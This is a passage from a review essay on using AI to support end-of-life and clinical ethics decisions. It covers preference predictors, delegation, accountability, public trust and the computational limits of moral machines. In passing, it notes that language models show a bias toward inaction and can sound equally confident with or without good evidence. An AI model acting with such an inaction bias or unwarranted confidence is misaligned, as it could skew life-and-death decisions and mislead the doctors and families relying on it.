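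The second step is more doubtful. If the woman had never thought about a 10% chance of survival, her answer might have depended on who asked her, and on whether they said "10% survive" or "90% die". Doctors can use a predictor to estimate how she would have answered one version of the question, but they would need some other way to decide which version matters.

A modest predictor could help in the fourth step. Suppose that the relatives and the predictor are each right 70% of the time, whichever answer is true, and that their errors are independent. The doctors initially think that the woman would have been as likely to refuse the ventilator as to accept it. Her daughter says she would have refused and her son says she would have accepted, so their opinions cancel out. If the predictor then predicts that she would have refused, the chance that she would have done so rises from 50% to 70%.

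If both children had said she would have accepted, the chance that they were right would have been 84%, and the predictor's disagreement would have lowered it only to 70%. In reality, the children's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because both children know the same stories about her. The predictor may share some of those mistakes if it learned from what the children said.

According to Earp and colleagues, Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor should be demonstrably better than surrogates before anyone uses it to settle disputes between them. Earp and colleagues think that a predictor that is only as accurate as surrogates could still be worthwhile, because it might be quicker, might keep relatives from feeling solely responsible, and could serve patients who have no relatives.

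The doctors would still have to decide whether a 70% chance that she would have refused is high enough to withdraw the ventilator. As with the threshold for "no hope", that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, so further predictions can't settle it. If the doctors also asked a language model to make the choice, its bias toward inaction might affect the result. They might also defer to the predictor without noticing that they had made a choice. Earp and colleagues warned in 2024 that language models can sound equally confident with or without good evidence, and suggested that predictions should come with an estimate of their uncertainty.

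### A prediction is not a reason

Some critics think that an accurate prediction can still fail to respect the patient. The strongest version of this objection, which Earp and colleagues attribute to Stephen John, holds that people deciding for a patient should use only the reasons, values and evidence that she used or would have used herself. Suppose a predictor predicts that the woman would refuse the ventilator, based on the fact that most women of her age and education would. She might well have refused it but objected to having the decision based on what other women would choose.

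The personalised version partly meets this objection by using what she wrote herself. But if a model has found that people who buy large-print books tend to refuse ventilators, her purchase of such books is evidence that she would refuse one, though it would not be her reason for refusing. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* reports a similar warning from the ethics committee of the Italian society of intensive care doctors. The committee warns that digital traces and recorded conversations do not automatically count as an expressed wish, since they may conflict with what the family says and the meaning of an old remark may have changed.

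However, excluding such evidence can mean that fewer patients receive the treatment they wanted. If surrogates alone get 68% of decisions right and a predictor would get 75%, doctors who followed the predictor would make the right decision for 70 more patients in every 1,000. Many people would accept being treated as a statistic for that better chance, but others would not. Earp and colleagues suggest asking people in advance whether they want a predictor and which of their data it may use, though this won't help patients who were never asked.

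Statistical patterns can also reflect past injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) notes that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have do-not-resuscitate orders, partly because of historical mistrust and partly because of cultural differences. A predictor trained on those orders might predict that a Black patient would want resuscitation. The orders alone do not show whether the pattern reflects what people in her community value or a fear that doctors would abandon her. The prediction may help her if it reflects those values, but if it reflects fear, a good doctor would want to address the fear before relying on the prediction.

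### Wishes that change

Even a perfect record of what someone wanted can be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' wishes about the end of life were stable, but about 30% changed them unpredictably. A model trained on the woman's emails from ten years ago may describe wishes she no longer has. A directive can be out of date too, as can a son's knowledge of his mother's wishes if they haven't had a serious conversation for years. Earp and colleagues point out that a predictor could at least include data from the past few weeks.

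Changes that would happen after treatment are more difficult. A Harvard bioethicist told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that people often adapt after devastating injuries, so what they wanted beforehand may shift. The woman might have refused the ventilator because she hated the idea of severe disability, yet come to value her life if doctors had kept her alive. An accurate predictor could show both that she would have refused and that she would later have been glad the doctors ignored her refusal. Substituted judgment requires doctors to follow the earlier preference, while someone concerned with her future welfare might give more weight to the later one, and more data would not settle which is right.

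This also makes predictors hard to test. Earp and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that if a patient recovers and says what she wanted, her illness may have changed her view. The best available method is the one used to test surrogates, in which researchers ask people with capacity about imagined situations and compare their answers with the predictions. Where possible, researchers could also question people shortly before they lose capacity and again if they recover, though they cannot follow up with patients who die.

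### Choosing what to predict

Someone has to make moral choices before a predictor can learn anything. Nikola Biller-Andorno and her colleagues found this out when they tried to develop one for resuscitation. Resuscitation seemed a good place to start because it requires a yes-or-no decision that depends heavily on the patient's preferences, which are often unknown. *AI support for ethical decision-making around resuscitation: proceed with care* (Biller-Andorno, Ferrario and colleagues, 2020) examined the idea through interviews and did not test how accurate a predictor would be.

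In an account on the BMJ's blogs, Biller-Andorno explains that the team soon ran into difficulty over what the system should predict. It could predict a patient's code status, the entry in the file that records whether staff should attempt resuscitation, or the code status the patient would have wanted. Hospitals have plenty of data on the first, but a system trained on these data learns what doctors did, including any habit of not asking patients. The second is closer to substituted judgment, but someone must first find enough people to say what they would want. Both versions might achieve 80% accuracy, but one figure would measure how often the system matched the recorded code status, and the other how often it matched what patients would want.

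Relatives do not all accept substituted judgment either. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient. Five said they would not use a predictor because they had decided according to the patient's best interests. Showing that they had used the wrong standard would require a moral argument, and evidence that a predictor is accurate could not provide one.

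Predictions might still help these relatives, since what is best for someone depends partly on what she values. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a 2025 review of the arguments, treats the patient's preferences as central to both standards. But the two standards can lead to opposite decisions from the same prediction. If the woman would have refused the ventilator only to spare her children the expense, substituted judgment supports withdrawing it, while a daughter concerned with her mother's best interests might keep it running and pay.

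### What doctors and relatives want from a predictor

Benzinger, Epping and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany, whose patients often lack capacity. The doctors came from an online panel and received €10 each, and 69% were men. They read about a future hospital program that predicts patients' preferences from their medical records. The program would assist doctors or relatives when a patient had no valid directive and her wishes were largely unknown. The doctors then rated statements about it on a five-point scale and described its opportunities and risks in their own words.

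On the whole they were hesitant but did not reject the idea. The table shows the opportunities and risks that they mentioned most often.

| Opportunity | Doctors | Risk | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster decisions | 122 | Dehumanised decisions | 146 |
| More objectivity, less bias | 88 | Too much reliance on the program | 55 |
| Other improvements to the process | 50 | Wrong predictions | 46 |

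Only 3 doctors saw no risks, and 21 saw no new opportunities. Doctors who thought it more important for a program to explain its predictions were slightly less likely to accept one (correlation −0.14). One doctor defended patients' right to make irrational decisions. Another shared the METHAD team's worry that healthy people underestimate life with a disability, and feared discrimination against disabled people, who often want maximum treatment. This objection would apply to a program trained on healthy people's answers to imagined scenarios.

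The doctors were more positive about clinical ethics services, in which trained staff discuss a difficult case with the people involved. About 82% had access to one, and nearly 92% of the rest wanted it. One doctor valued ethics discussions because staff and relatives stop to consider whether what they are doing is good, is meaningful, and is what the patient wants. A predictor could help with the last of these questions, but staff and relatives would still have to discuss the first two.

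The experienced surrogates were more welcoming, and 21 of the 26 supported using predictors. They feared that hospitals might use the predictors to deny expensive care, or that predictions might be biased against minorities. They also thought that surrogates should determine how to make the decision, regardless of what the patient would have preferred.

Patients may not agree that the decision belongs to their family. Earp and colleagues cite evidence that only 21.8% of patients still gave priority to their family's involvement after learning that surrogates often do not know what patients want. The woman's children might both insist on deciding, when their mother would have preferred the doctors to follow an accurate prediction.

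## Who must justify the decision and answer for it

If the doctors withdraw the woman's ventilator, her son will probably ask who decided this and why. He may ask even if a computer system correctly recommended it. The quality of the doctors' answer depends partly on what they did with the recommendation.

### Advice, defaults and unreviewed decisions

A hospital can use the system for advice, in which case the doctor reads the recommendation, compares it with what she knows, and decides. It can also make the recommendation the default, so that staff carry it out unless somebody objects, perhaps by writing a justification for the head of department. Or it can let the system issue orders without review, which staff then carry out.

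In *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) imagine an adviser that is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but takes account of the user's own principles and values. They argue that it would therefore respect and even enhance the user's moral autonomy. This is plausible for someone deciding how much of her own money to give away. In a hospital, however, the user is usually a doctor, and a program that made her more faithful to her own values could lead her further from the patient's.

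Whether a hospital is using a system for advice depends on what its doctors do as well as on its written policy. If doctors may reject any recommendation but never do, the recommendations have become defaults.

### Replacing an action with behaviour

Semler argues that it can be wrong to hand over a moral decision even to a system that decides correctly. In her main example, an executive called Camilla has to dismiss one of two employees, and there are better reasons for dismissing one than the other. Company policy allows her to delegate the choice. She could toss a coin, ask her assistant manager, or use an AI system. Semler stipulates that the assistant and the system would both pick the employee Camilla would have picked, and would both supply the right reasons. She thinks Camilla would still do something wrong by using the system. Her reasoning is roughly as follows:

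1. The assistant manager performs an action when he chooses, because he forms beliefs and intentions and acts on them.
2. Existing AI systems have no beliefs or intentions, so what they do is mere behaviour, like the wind knocking someone over.
3. Behaviour can harm a person but cannot wrong her, since something without moral obligations cannot break any.
4. A person can demand an apology, compensation or an admission of fault from someone who wronged her, but she has no such claim against the wind.
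5. So if Camilla uses the system, the employee who loses her job cannot make these demands about the choice itself.

One objection is that it is better to suffer only a harm than both a harm and a wrong. Semler replies by analogy that a person who never makes promises never breaks one, but the people around her miss out on something valuable. Another objection is that the employee can still complain about Camilla. Semler accepts this but thinks the complaint misidentifies the wrong. The employee would be complaining that an algorithm chose, but her grievance is that she was the wrong person to dismiss.

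Semler also thinks Camilla herself loses out, because people who hand over their hardest moral decisions get less practice at making them and may become worse at it. They also lose a kind of contact with the people their decisions affect.

Suppose the system decided without review, misread "no hope of recovery", and stopped the woman's ventilator. On Semler's account, her son could complain that the hospital let a program decide, but not that anyone wronged his mother in the decision itself. That seems too narrow. If a hospital buys cheap drug pumps and one of them gives a patient a fatal overdose, her family can accuse the hospital of killing her through negligence, not just of poor purchasing, even though the pump had no obligations. The son could make the same accusation if the hospital had failed to test the system.

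Semler's argument is stronger if everyone was careful and nobody could have foreseen the system's mistake, because the death then looks like bad luck. But a careful doctor can also make an unforeseeable mistake, and it is not obvious that this wrongs her patient. The clearer difference is that the doctor considered this patient's case and can tell the son what she was thinking.

### Scores that people agree to obey

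Hospitals sometimes choose to limit their own discretion. Many emergency plans for a shortage of ventilators have used the SOFA score, which rates the failure of six organ systems from 0 to 4 each, so that 24 is the worst total. Suppose the woman scores 14, another patient scores 7, and the plan gives the only ventilator to the patient with the lower score. Nobody at the bedside weighs the two patients' claims, and the score that decides between them is not a moral agent. If Semler's argument rules out every delegation of this kind, it rules out the plan. Yet many doctors would rather follow a plan than choose between their own patients, because it prevents favouritism and spares them a dreadful choice.

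Semler makes exceptions: people may delegate when little is at stake for those affected, or when those affected have waived their claim to a human decision. She also mentions the philosopher John Danaher's suggestion that delegation may sometimes be better for tragic choices, in which every option leaves a moral stain. Choosing which of two patients gets the last ventilator may be such a choice.

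But the plan can be defended without calling it an exception, because the people who wrote it performed a moral action. They decided that the chance of survival should settle who gets a ventilator, and they knew how the plan would apply to scores of 14 and 7. A patient's family who think this is unfair can demand that they justify it. If the score underestimated some groups' chances, those groups would have a complaint against the people who chose it. The committee that specified when to withdraw a ventilator from a patient who would never talk again also performed a moral action, and it can be asked to justify its decision too.

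People who buy a language model usually have not decided how it should treat a 10% chance of survival, and they cannot look up what it will do. METHAD is an intermediate case, because ethicists supplied the verdicts but an algorithm set the weights. Semler's objection is therefore strongest when nobody settled the moral question before handing the decision to a machine, and much weaker against a simple program that applies a rule people have openly adopted.

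The comparison with triage is also limited. When patients compete for a ventilator, judging them all by the same standard is a large part of fairness. If there is no shortage, the decision about the woman depends mainly on what she wanted, and a uniform standard has no such advantage. She could have written in her directive that she would accept a program's verdict, but she didn't, and Semler holds that the waiver has to come from the person affected.

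### Whether anyone can explain the recommendation

Byrnes and Robinson (2025), in *Transparency and Authority Concerns with Using AI to Make Ethical Recommendations*, object to programs that learn from cases labelled by ethicists. Their main example is based on a case one of them encountered as a clinical ethicist. A 17-year-old who had been HIV-positive since birth was in hospital for something minor. He grew tired of medical procedures and began refusing his antiretroviral drugs. Both his refusal and the thought of forcing the drugs on him distressed the nurses.

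The ethicist agreed that staff may sometimes force a life-saving drug on a distressed patient, especially if he needs only one dose. But this patient needed his drugs twice a day indefinitely, and he would get the long-term benefit only if he cooperated. Once the staff saw this difference, they could explain to his family and their colleagues why they should not force him.

A program might have given the same verdict. If it resembled METHAD, the staff might also have learned that it gave autonomy more weight than beneficence. Byrnes and Robinson compare this to explaining why a football team won by saying that it scored more points. If the right course is the one with the stronger moral reasons, then "autonomy outweighed beneficence" only repeats that the staff should respect the refusal. The family want to know why autonomy outweighed beneficence here, when it might not have for a single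 dose.

Demaree-Cotton and colleagues think explicit weights can nevertheless make a committee's reasoning more transparent. People often have strong moral intuitions without knowing what produced them or how much each factor contributed. Suppose a program gives autonomy a weight of 0.6 and beneficence 0.4, and recommends withdrawing the woman's ventilator, while the committee wants to continue. Comparing the two views may show the committee that it gives beneficence more weight, and it then has to ask why. The members may think she wrote the directive with a different illness in mind, so her refusal counts for less. They can give this reason to her daughter, who wanted the ventilator withdrawn.

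These two arguments are compatible. Byrnes and Robinson show that the weights do not justify a decision, and Demaree-Cotton and colleagues need only the claim that the weights can prompt people to find a justification. But that benefit requires weights that people can read, which a language model does not have. It also requires the committee to look for the justification itself. If the members only copied the program's weights into a letter to the daughter, they would not be giving her a justification.

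A language model can produce arguments for another program's recommendation, but Byrnes and Robinson think its explanation would be a rationalisation. They compare it to that of an obstetrician who recommends a caesarean because he wants to play golf, then searches online for respectable reasons to give the patient. Other doctors may recommend the operation for those reasons, but they are not why he recommended it.

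They are right that it would not explain how the other program reached its recommendation. But explaining a recommendation is different from justifying the treatment. If the caesarean was safer for one of the reasons the obstetrician found, there was a good case for it, although his patient should still find another doctor. Similarly, if a chatbot had pointed out that forcing the drugs on the boy twice a day would not work for long, the nurses could have checked this and given it as their own reason without knowing why the chatbot wrote it. They would need to know much more about how it works before accepting its next recommendation unchecked.

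### Advice that counts without being binding

Byrnes and Robinson's other objection is a dilemma about authority. If staff can reject a program's recommendations, they will follow them only when they already agree, so there is little point in asking. If staff have to follow the recommendations, nobody will stop the bad ones, which even a typing error could cause. The hospital could pay an ethicist to check every case, but then it would not need the program.

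Doctors are also free to reject a human ethicist's advice, as Byrnes and Robinson acknowledge. But an ethicist gives reasons, which pressures the doctors to answer them, and she can reply. She can also ask questions and learn details that a form has no room for. By the end, she and the staff may share the decision. In *Clinicians Are Turning to AI Tools for Help with Ethical Decisions*, Kusterbeck (2024) quotes the ethicist Craig Klugman, who says that an algorithm is probably easier to ignore than a person who has written a note in the patient's chart. Another ethicist quoted there, Benjamin Krohmal, says that talking to everyone involved very often resolves a disagreement that had seemed fixed, or turns up a fact that changes the answer.

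However, staff can treat a recommendation as evidence without ignoring or obeying it. Suppose that out of 100 yes-or-no decisions, the staff would get 80 right and the program 75, and that their errors are independent. They would disagree in 35 cases, and the staff would be wrong in 15 of these. In the 65 cases where they agreed, both would be wrong only 5 times. If the hospital sent every disagreement to an ethicist, she would review 35 cases instead of 100 and could correct up to 15 of the staff's 20 mistakes.

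So a program can be useful even if an ethicist has to check some of its recommendations. The real benefit would be smaller, because the program relies on what the staff enter and some of their mistakes will carry over into its recommendations. The staff would also have to record their own view before seeing the recommendation, or they might agree with it only because they had read it first.

### Reasons for and against in the literature

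Benzinger, Ursin and colleagues (2023), in *Should Artificial Intelligence be used to support clinical ethical decision-making?*, collected researchers' published arguments. They searched four databases in September 2022 and analysed 44 papers (24 articles and 20 commentaries). Only one of the papers was based on empirical research, and most were about METHAD or the patient preference predictor. The table gives some of the main reasons, grouped by principle.

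| Principle | Reason for using AI | Reason against |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | More patients might get the treatment they would have wanted | Statistical patterns might replace attention to the individual |
| Beneficence | Small hospitals without an ethics service could get help | Programs may miss the context and cannot respond with empathy |
| Non-maleficence | Advice might ease the strain on relatives | Relatives might lose confidence if a program contradicted them |
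| Justice | Programs might make decisions less biased | Programs might repeat old biases, or hospitals might adjust them to save money |

Some of the papers claim that AI cannot reproduce ethical deliberation because it lacks human characteristics such as empathy and a grasp of context. The point about context was fair for METHAD, with its fixed form, but is less convincing for language models, since the search took place before ChatGPT's release. The point about empathy is stronger if deliberation includes looking after the people who take part. A good ethicist might notice that the woman's son understands the prognosis but needs another day before he can talk about it. A program could recommend the right treatment without being any help with that.

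Benzinger and colleagues were surprised that most of the papers did not mention whether anyone could explain a program's recommendations, a standard topic in the wider debate about AI. They were also surprised that the papers said almost nothing about how people and machines would work together. They point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure how good human ethics services are, which makes it hard to show that a program improves on them.

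The review did not grade the quality of the arguments, so it shows what people have argued, but not which side is right. The number of papers about autonomy, for example, partly reflects the fact that most of the proposed programs predict patients' preferences.

### Public distrust of artificial advisers

Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four preregistered studies with 2,604 participants in total. In the first, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom each considered two dilemmas about killing one person to save others. In one, for example, someone can smother a crying baby so that enemy soldiers do not find the people hiding in a cellar. In another, someone can redirect poisonous gas from a hospital room with six patients into a room with one.

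Each participant read advice from two advisers, either both human experts or both AI systems. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong. The human and AI advisers gave the same recommendations and justifications. Participants then rated the advisers on scales from 1 to 7.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, were less willing to rely on them in future, and said they would blame someone more for following AI advice. After Myers and Everett controlled for whether participants agreed with the advice, having a human adviser had a standardised effect on trust of 0.32 in dilemmas where the death was a side effect and 0.14 where it was the means of saving the others. Agreement had a larger effect, at 0.48 and 0.58 respectively. Participants who agreed with an AI adviser were also less likely to expect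 to agree next time than those who agreed with a human, possibly because they thought good advice from an AI might be a fluke.

The second study, with 1,030 people, included some dilemmas closer to everyday life, such as whether to spend a week building houses for charity or keeping a lonely mother company. Participants again trusted the AI advisers less than the human ones, and they expected AI to give more utilitarian advice.

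This distrust does not show that using AI advisers is wrong. The human and AI advisers said the same things, so participants were not reacting to worse advice. They may have had a good reason to care about the source, such as that nobody can hold a program to account. In that case, the argument against using AI advisers is that reason rather than the distrust, and we can examine it directly.

Attitudes to AI advice also seem to depend on whether people have read any. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave dilemmas from the New York Times's ethics column to 642 participants in three groups. In the group that saw only the dilemmas, 72.6% of choices favoured a human expert over an AI such as ChatGPT. The figure was 53.2% in the group that read labelled advice from the columnist and GPT-4, and 46.3% in the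 group that read the advice without labels. Part of the drop from 72.6% to 53.2% may come from the wording, because the first group was asked whose advice they would prefer and the second which piece of advice was more useful.

Distrust still matters in practice. If the woman's son does not trust the system, the doctor needs a justification that does not depend on his trust. She can give him one if she can explain the decision in her own words, but not if she can say only that the system recommended withdrawal.

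### Who answers for a mistake

Suppose the doctors withdraw the ventilator on the system's recommendation, and it later emerges that the woman had told a friend she would accept a 10% chance. *Transparency and Authority Concerns* lists the people her family might hold responsible: the doctor or nurse who followed the recommendation, the programmers or their company, and the managers who approved the system. Byrnes and Robinson argue that responsibility depends partly on authority, meaning who was in charge and who could have prevented the outcome. Staff have less authority when the hospital gives more of it to the program.

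If the doctor was free to reject the recommendation, she should answer for following it, much as she would for relying on a colleague's opinion. She may have a good answer, for example that she read the directive, spoke to both children and had no reason to suspect that the friend knew anything. If the hospital made the recommendation a default and discouraged objections, its managers should answer for much of what followed. If no doctor reviewed the decision, the managers who allowed this are the obvious people to answer for it. Under any of these policies, the developers should answer for faults they hid or should have found.

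*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* summarises research in which people judged humans more blameworthy than AI systems for the same harmful action, and shifted the blame for the AI's action to its designers. People who assign blame this way may not be putting it where it belongs. A hospital manager could exploit this tendency by blaming the software company.

Semler discusses two ways responsibility can go wrong. In a responsibility gap, a machine causes harm and nobody can properly bear responsibility for it. In a "moral crumple zone", a person takes the blame for a machine's decision that she could not control, as the front of a car takes the force of a crash. A doctor who has to approve sixty recommendations in a night shift is in that position, because her signature protects the hospital but she has no real chance to find the mistakes.

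It is hard to tell from people's own accounts whether they defer to a machine. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants often doubted a robot adviser's moral authority. One wrote that it "does not know moral correctness". None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons. But people whom the advice had swayed without their noticing might say the same things. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) reports that advice about sacrificing one life to save five influenced people even when it came with no argument. Neither study observed doctors treating patients.

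A hospital could test whether its doctors catch the system's mistakes by giving them invented cases in which some recommendations are clearly wrong. If the doctors approve most of the wrong recommendations, their review adds little. This would be a better test than looking at how often doctors reject recommendations, because a low rejection rate might mean that the system is very good. If the hospital knew that the system was wrong in 100 of every 1,000 cases and the doctors rejected only 10 recommendations, it could conclude that at least 90 mistakes got through, but usually nobody knows how many recommendations are wrong. To review a recommendation properly, a doctor needs time to read the record, access to the evidence the system used, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for it.

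### A judgment reserved for clinicians in California

California's Senate Bill 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, took effect on 1 January 2025. It applies to health plans and health insurers that use AI, algorithms or other software in utilization review, in which insurers decide whether a treatment is medically necessary and so whether to cover it. The software may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may make that decision. They must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

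If the woman's insurer used a program that classed another week on the ventilator as unnecessary, a qualified person would have to review her case before the insurer could refuse to pay. But the act would not apply to a hospital system that recommended withdrawing the ventilator because of her directive, since that is not a decision about insurance cover. The act also sets no minimum time for the review, so an insurer could employ a physician who spends only a few seconds on each case. Regulators or a court would then have to decide whether that physician had considered the patient's circumstances.

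## What more capable systems would and would not change

California's act reserves some decisions for licensed professionals, however good an insurer's software becomes. Many other objections to machines concern what current systems do badly, and these may weaken as systems improve. An objection is more likely to weaken if people can say what success would look like, because engineers can then train a system towards it and testers can check the result. A more capable system will not help much if people disagree about what success would be, or if the matter does not depend on skill.

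### Sorting the limits

The table applies this test to the main abilities that sceptics say machines lack.

| Limit | Would more capability help? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a case in ordinary prose | It already has | Language models accept notes, letters and remarks, while METHAD accepted only 20 answers |
| Considering a factor that no designer listed | It already has | A user can type it in, and models often raise such factors themselves |
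| Keeping a verdict stable when only the wording changes | It could | Testers know in advance that the verdict should stay the same |
| Noticing that an important fact is missing | It could | Testers can delete a fact and see whether the system asks for it |
| Seeing that a rule defeats its own purpose in a case | It could | Doctors agree about many such cases, so testers can use those |
| Giving the reasons that produced the verdict | It could | Testers can change a stated reason and see whether the verdict changes |
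| Settling a disagreement about values | Only in part | Nobody has an agreed answer to train or test against |
| Discovering a wish that the patient never formed | No | There is no fact to discover |
| Having the authority to decide | No | Authority comes from patients, families and the law |

More capable systems can reduce a limitation without removing it. In 2022, Meier and colleagues expected machines to do worse than ethicists, at least at first, because machines could not take account of a case's more exceptional features. A language model can consider the remark that the woman on the ventilator once made to her son, but it may still overlook the remark if it is on page 312 of her file.

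Nobody knows whether later systems will overcome the limits marked "it could". But the claim that they never will is a prediction that testers can check.

Jakob Stenseke's *How to build nice robots* (2025) lists "Morality is contentious" and "Morality is hard" as separate challenges for building moral machines. More capability helps mainly with the second. It may also reduce disagreement that rests on a mistake. If the woman's son wants to continue because he has confused her 10% chance of surviving with a 10% chance of going home, a patient explanation might change his mind. A very able system might even find an argument that persuades both children. But if they understand all the facts and still disagree about whether doctors should ever let someone die who might have lived, and the system sides with the daughter, the son can't independently check its answer the way he could check a sum.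 He can only consider its argument as he would anyone else's.

Training doesn't avoid this problem. Stenseke argues elsewhere that developers of a moral learning system need a fairly clear idea of what counts as good performance before it can learn anything. They have to choose the examples, the labels and the features that make two cases similar. He concludes that justifying these choices is the main difficulty in moral machine learning, and that the amount of computation matters less.

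Lack of authority is the clearest example of a limit that skill does not remove. A retired professor of intensive care visiting a friend on the ward may be the best judge of the woman's situation in the building, but the professor has no right to turn off the woman's ventilator.

### Calculations that no machine can finish

Some limits on machines are mathematical. Stenseke (2023), in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, examines moral problems using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. He begins with the example of a customer at a salad bar. She could rate each ingredient separately and take everything that scores well, which is quick even with a thousand ingredients, but some of her choices might not go together, such as pineapple and sun-dried tomatoes. To be sure of getting the best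 salad, she has to consider every combination, and *n* ingredients make 2^*n* − 1 salads. With 30 ingredients and one second per salad, this would take her 34 years.

Similarly, two drugs that each help a patient may harm her together. The order of actions can matter too, because sedating a patient before asking what she wants is different from asking her first. If a plan may include any number of the available actions, each at most once, the number of possible plans grows as follows. The last column is for a computer that evaluates a billion plans per second.

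| Available actions | Plans if order is irrelevant | Plans if order matters | Time to check every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 64 | Less than a millionth of a second |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,864,100 | A hundredth of a second |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | About 6.6 × 10^18 | About 210 years |
| 30 | 1,073,741,823 | About 7.2 × 10^32 | About 23 million billion years |

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³, and intractable if the number grows like 2^*n* or faster. They count steps instead of seconds because a faster computer still has to take the same steps. A computer a thousand times faster than the one in the table could check every ordered plan for 22 actions in those 210 years, but not for 23.

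Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, have the problem of finding the best plan. Stenseke makes this easier by assuming that they can look up the value of any plan in one step. In reality they would also have to predict results, often from a network of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. If the causes form a simple chain, the calculation is quick. For networks in general, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists, but this is unproven. Even approximating the probabilities is NP-hard in general. Designers can simplify the network, but then it may no longer describe the patient correctly.

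Moral theories based on duties or character also face formal limits. In one formal logic for reasoning about what agents ought to do, no procedure can determine for every set of statements whether they are consistent. The "no free lunch" theorem applies to systems that learn virtue from examples. Suppose a program predicts whether each of three days will be sunny or rainy, and all eight possible sequences are equally likely. Every learning method will then be right half the time on average. A method does better only if the world has a pattern that fits the method's assumptions.

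Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible, and that developers should aim for the best that limited resources allow. If human thinking is a kind of computation, similar limits apply to people. Stenseke proposes a "moral tractability thesis", on which the computations that make up human moral thinking must be tractable. He also argues that a moral theory meant to guide people's actions should not require calculations they cannot carry out. He accepts that the step from computers to human morality is speculative, since people also rely on emotions, relationships and habits that his analysis leaves out. In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) propose another formal framework for the computational demands that moral problems place on agents with limited resources.

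These results don't support the claim that machines need human moral abilities, because people have no known way around the same obstacles. The results also mostly concern the worst case and finding the best possible answer, whereas real patients usually have a few sensible options. The woman's doctors have two, both easy to identify. Her case is difficult because people disagree about how to value each option, and Stenseke takes those values as given when analyzing plans.

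### Emergencies with too many decisions

The trade-off between a good answer and a quick one matters more when time is limited. Stenseke (2022), in earlier work with Christian Balkenius, points out that the choice of moral theory and the way programmers turn it into an algorithm can greatly affect how long a decision takes. Their examples include robotic surgeons operating on critically ill patients.

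Meier and colleagues think machines may eventually become efficient, accurate and transparent enough to replace human ethical decisions in overwhelming emergencies that require more moral decisions than people could make. They think machines will probably always be inferior in other situations. They do not say which, but they ask whether doctors could ever give up the human bond with a patient when making ethical decisions, and whether empathy should guide such decisions instead of cold calculation.

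A machine can be worth using in an emergency even if it is not as good as a doctor. Suppose 120 patients arrive after an explosion and the staff have time to think properly about only 20 of them. They decide correctly for 90% of these, or 18 patients. They treat the other 100 in order of arrival, which is right half the time. That makes 68 correct decisions. If a program instead decided correctly for 75% of those 100 patients, the total would rise to 93, even though the program is less accurate than a doctor with time to think.

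METHAD could not have been that program, however, because its designers left out justice, and the main problem in such an emergency is that patients compete for the same staff and equipment. A hospital might do better with a simple triage score agreed in advance, which the program would only have to apply quickly. So the machine may need rather little moral ability in the setting where Meier and colleagues find replacement most promising.

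### Moral agents without feelings

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* (2025), Semler supposes that developers succeed in building artificial agents that reason reliably about morality and act for moral reasons, but have no conscious experiences. A hospital choosing between two equally competent human doctors for a moral decision would have no reason to prefer either. Semler argues that it should not always be indifferent between a human doctor and one of these artificial agents.

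Semler's argument starts from two differences between people and an artificial agent of this kind. The agent could wrong a person, but a person could not wrong it, because it would have no welfare or rights. It would also know that grief is bad for the woman's son and take this into account in its decisions, but it could not feel sorry for him. Semler thinks these differences limit what relationships people can have with the agent and how they can hold it responsible.

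In her thesis, Semler compares a mechanic with a military commander. The mechanic has to decide whether to move a customer up the queue because the customer's cat is ill. An artificial mechanic could do this well, since the customer needs only a working car and a fair hearing. The commander has to decide whether to send a soldier on a potentially fatal mission. Semler thinks soldiers need to share a sense of solidarity with their commander. They also expect a commander to feel the weight of the decision and live with it afterwards.

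She thinks artificial agents should not serve on juries at all, because jurors are supposed to be the defendant's peers and take part in blaming or refusing to blame him. She also cites Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson's argument that some decisions should be made by people who could one day be subject to them. Artificial jurors would not meet this condition because they could not become defendants.

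Doctors are an intermediate case. Semler thinks patients may have no reason to prefer a human for a single appointment or a screening test. During long treatment, they may want a doctor who cares about them and would feel guilty if she failed them. Semler allows that the answer may depend on the patient, since some people value the relationship more than others.

One objection is that people already form attachments to chatbots, including some they know have no feelings. Semler accepts that their affection is real and may do them good, but she compares it to a fan's love for a celebrity who has never heard of him. Another objection is that an artificial agent could do everything that guilt leads people to do, such as admitting fault, making amends and behaving better. Companies can do these things too, but if a company spills oil into the sea and pays for the damage, many people still want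 someone to feel bad about it.

The woman on the ventilator falls between Semler's examples. Her intensive care doctors may have met her only four days ago, when she was already unconscious, so she would have no long relationship with them to lose. But the decision may end her life, and her children may want it to be made by someone who will remember it. Their wish is reasonable, but it is unclear how much it should count. A consultant who has withdrawn ventilation from hundreds of patients may feel very little the next time, and few people would say that this alone made the consultant unfit to decide.

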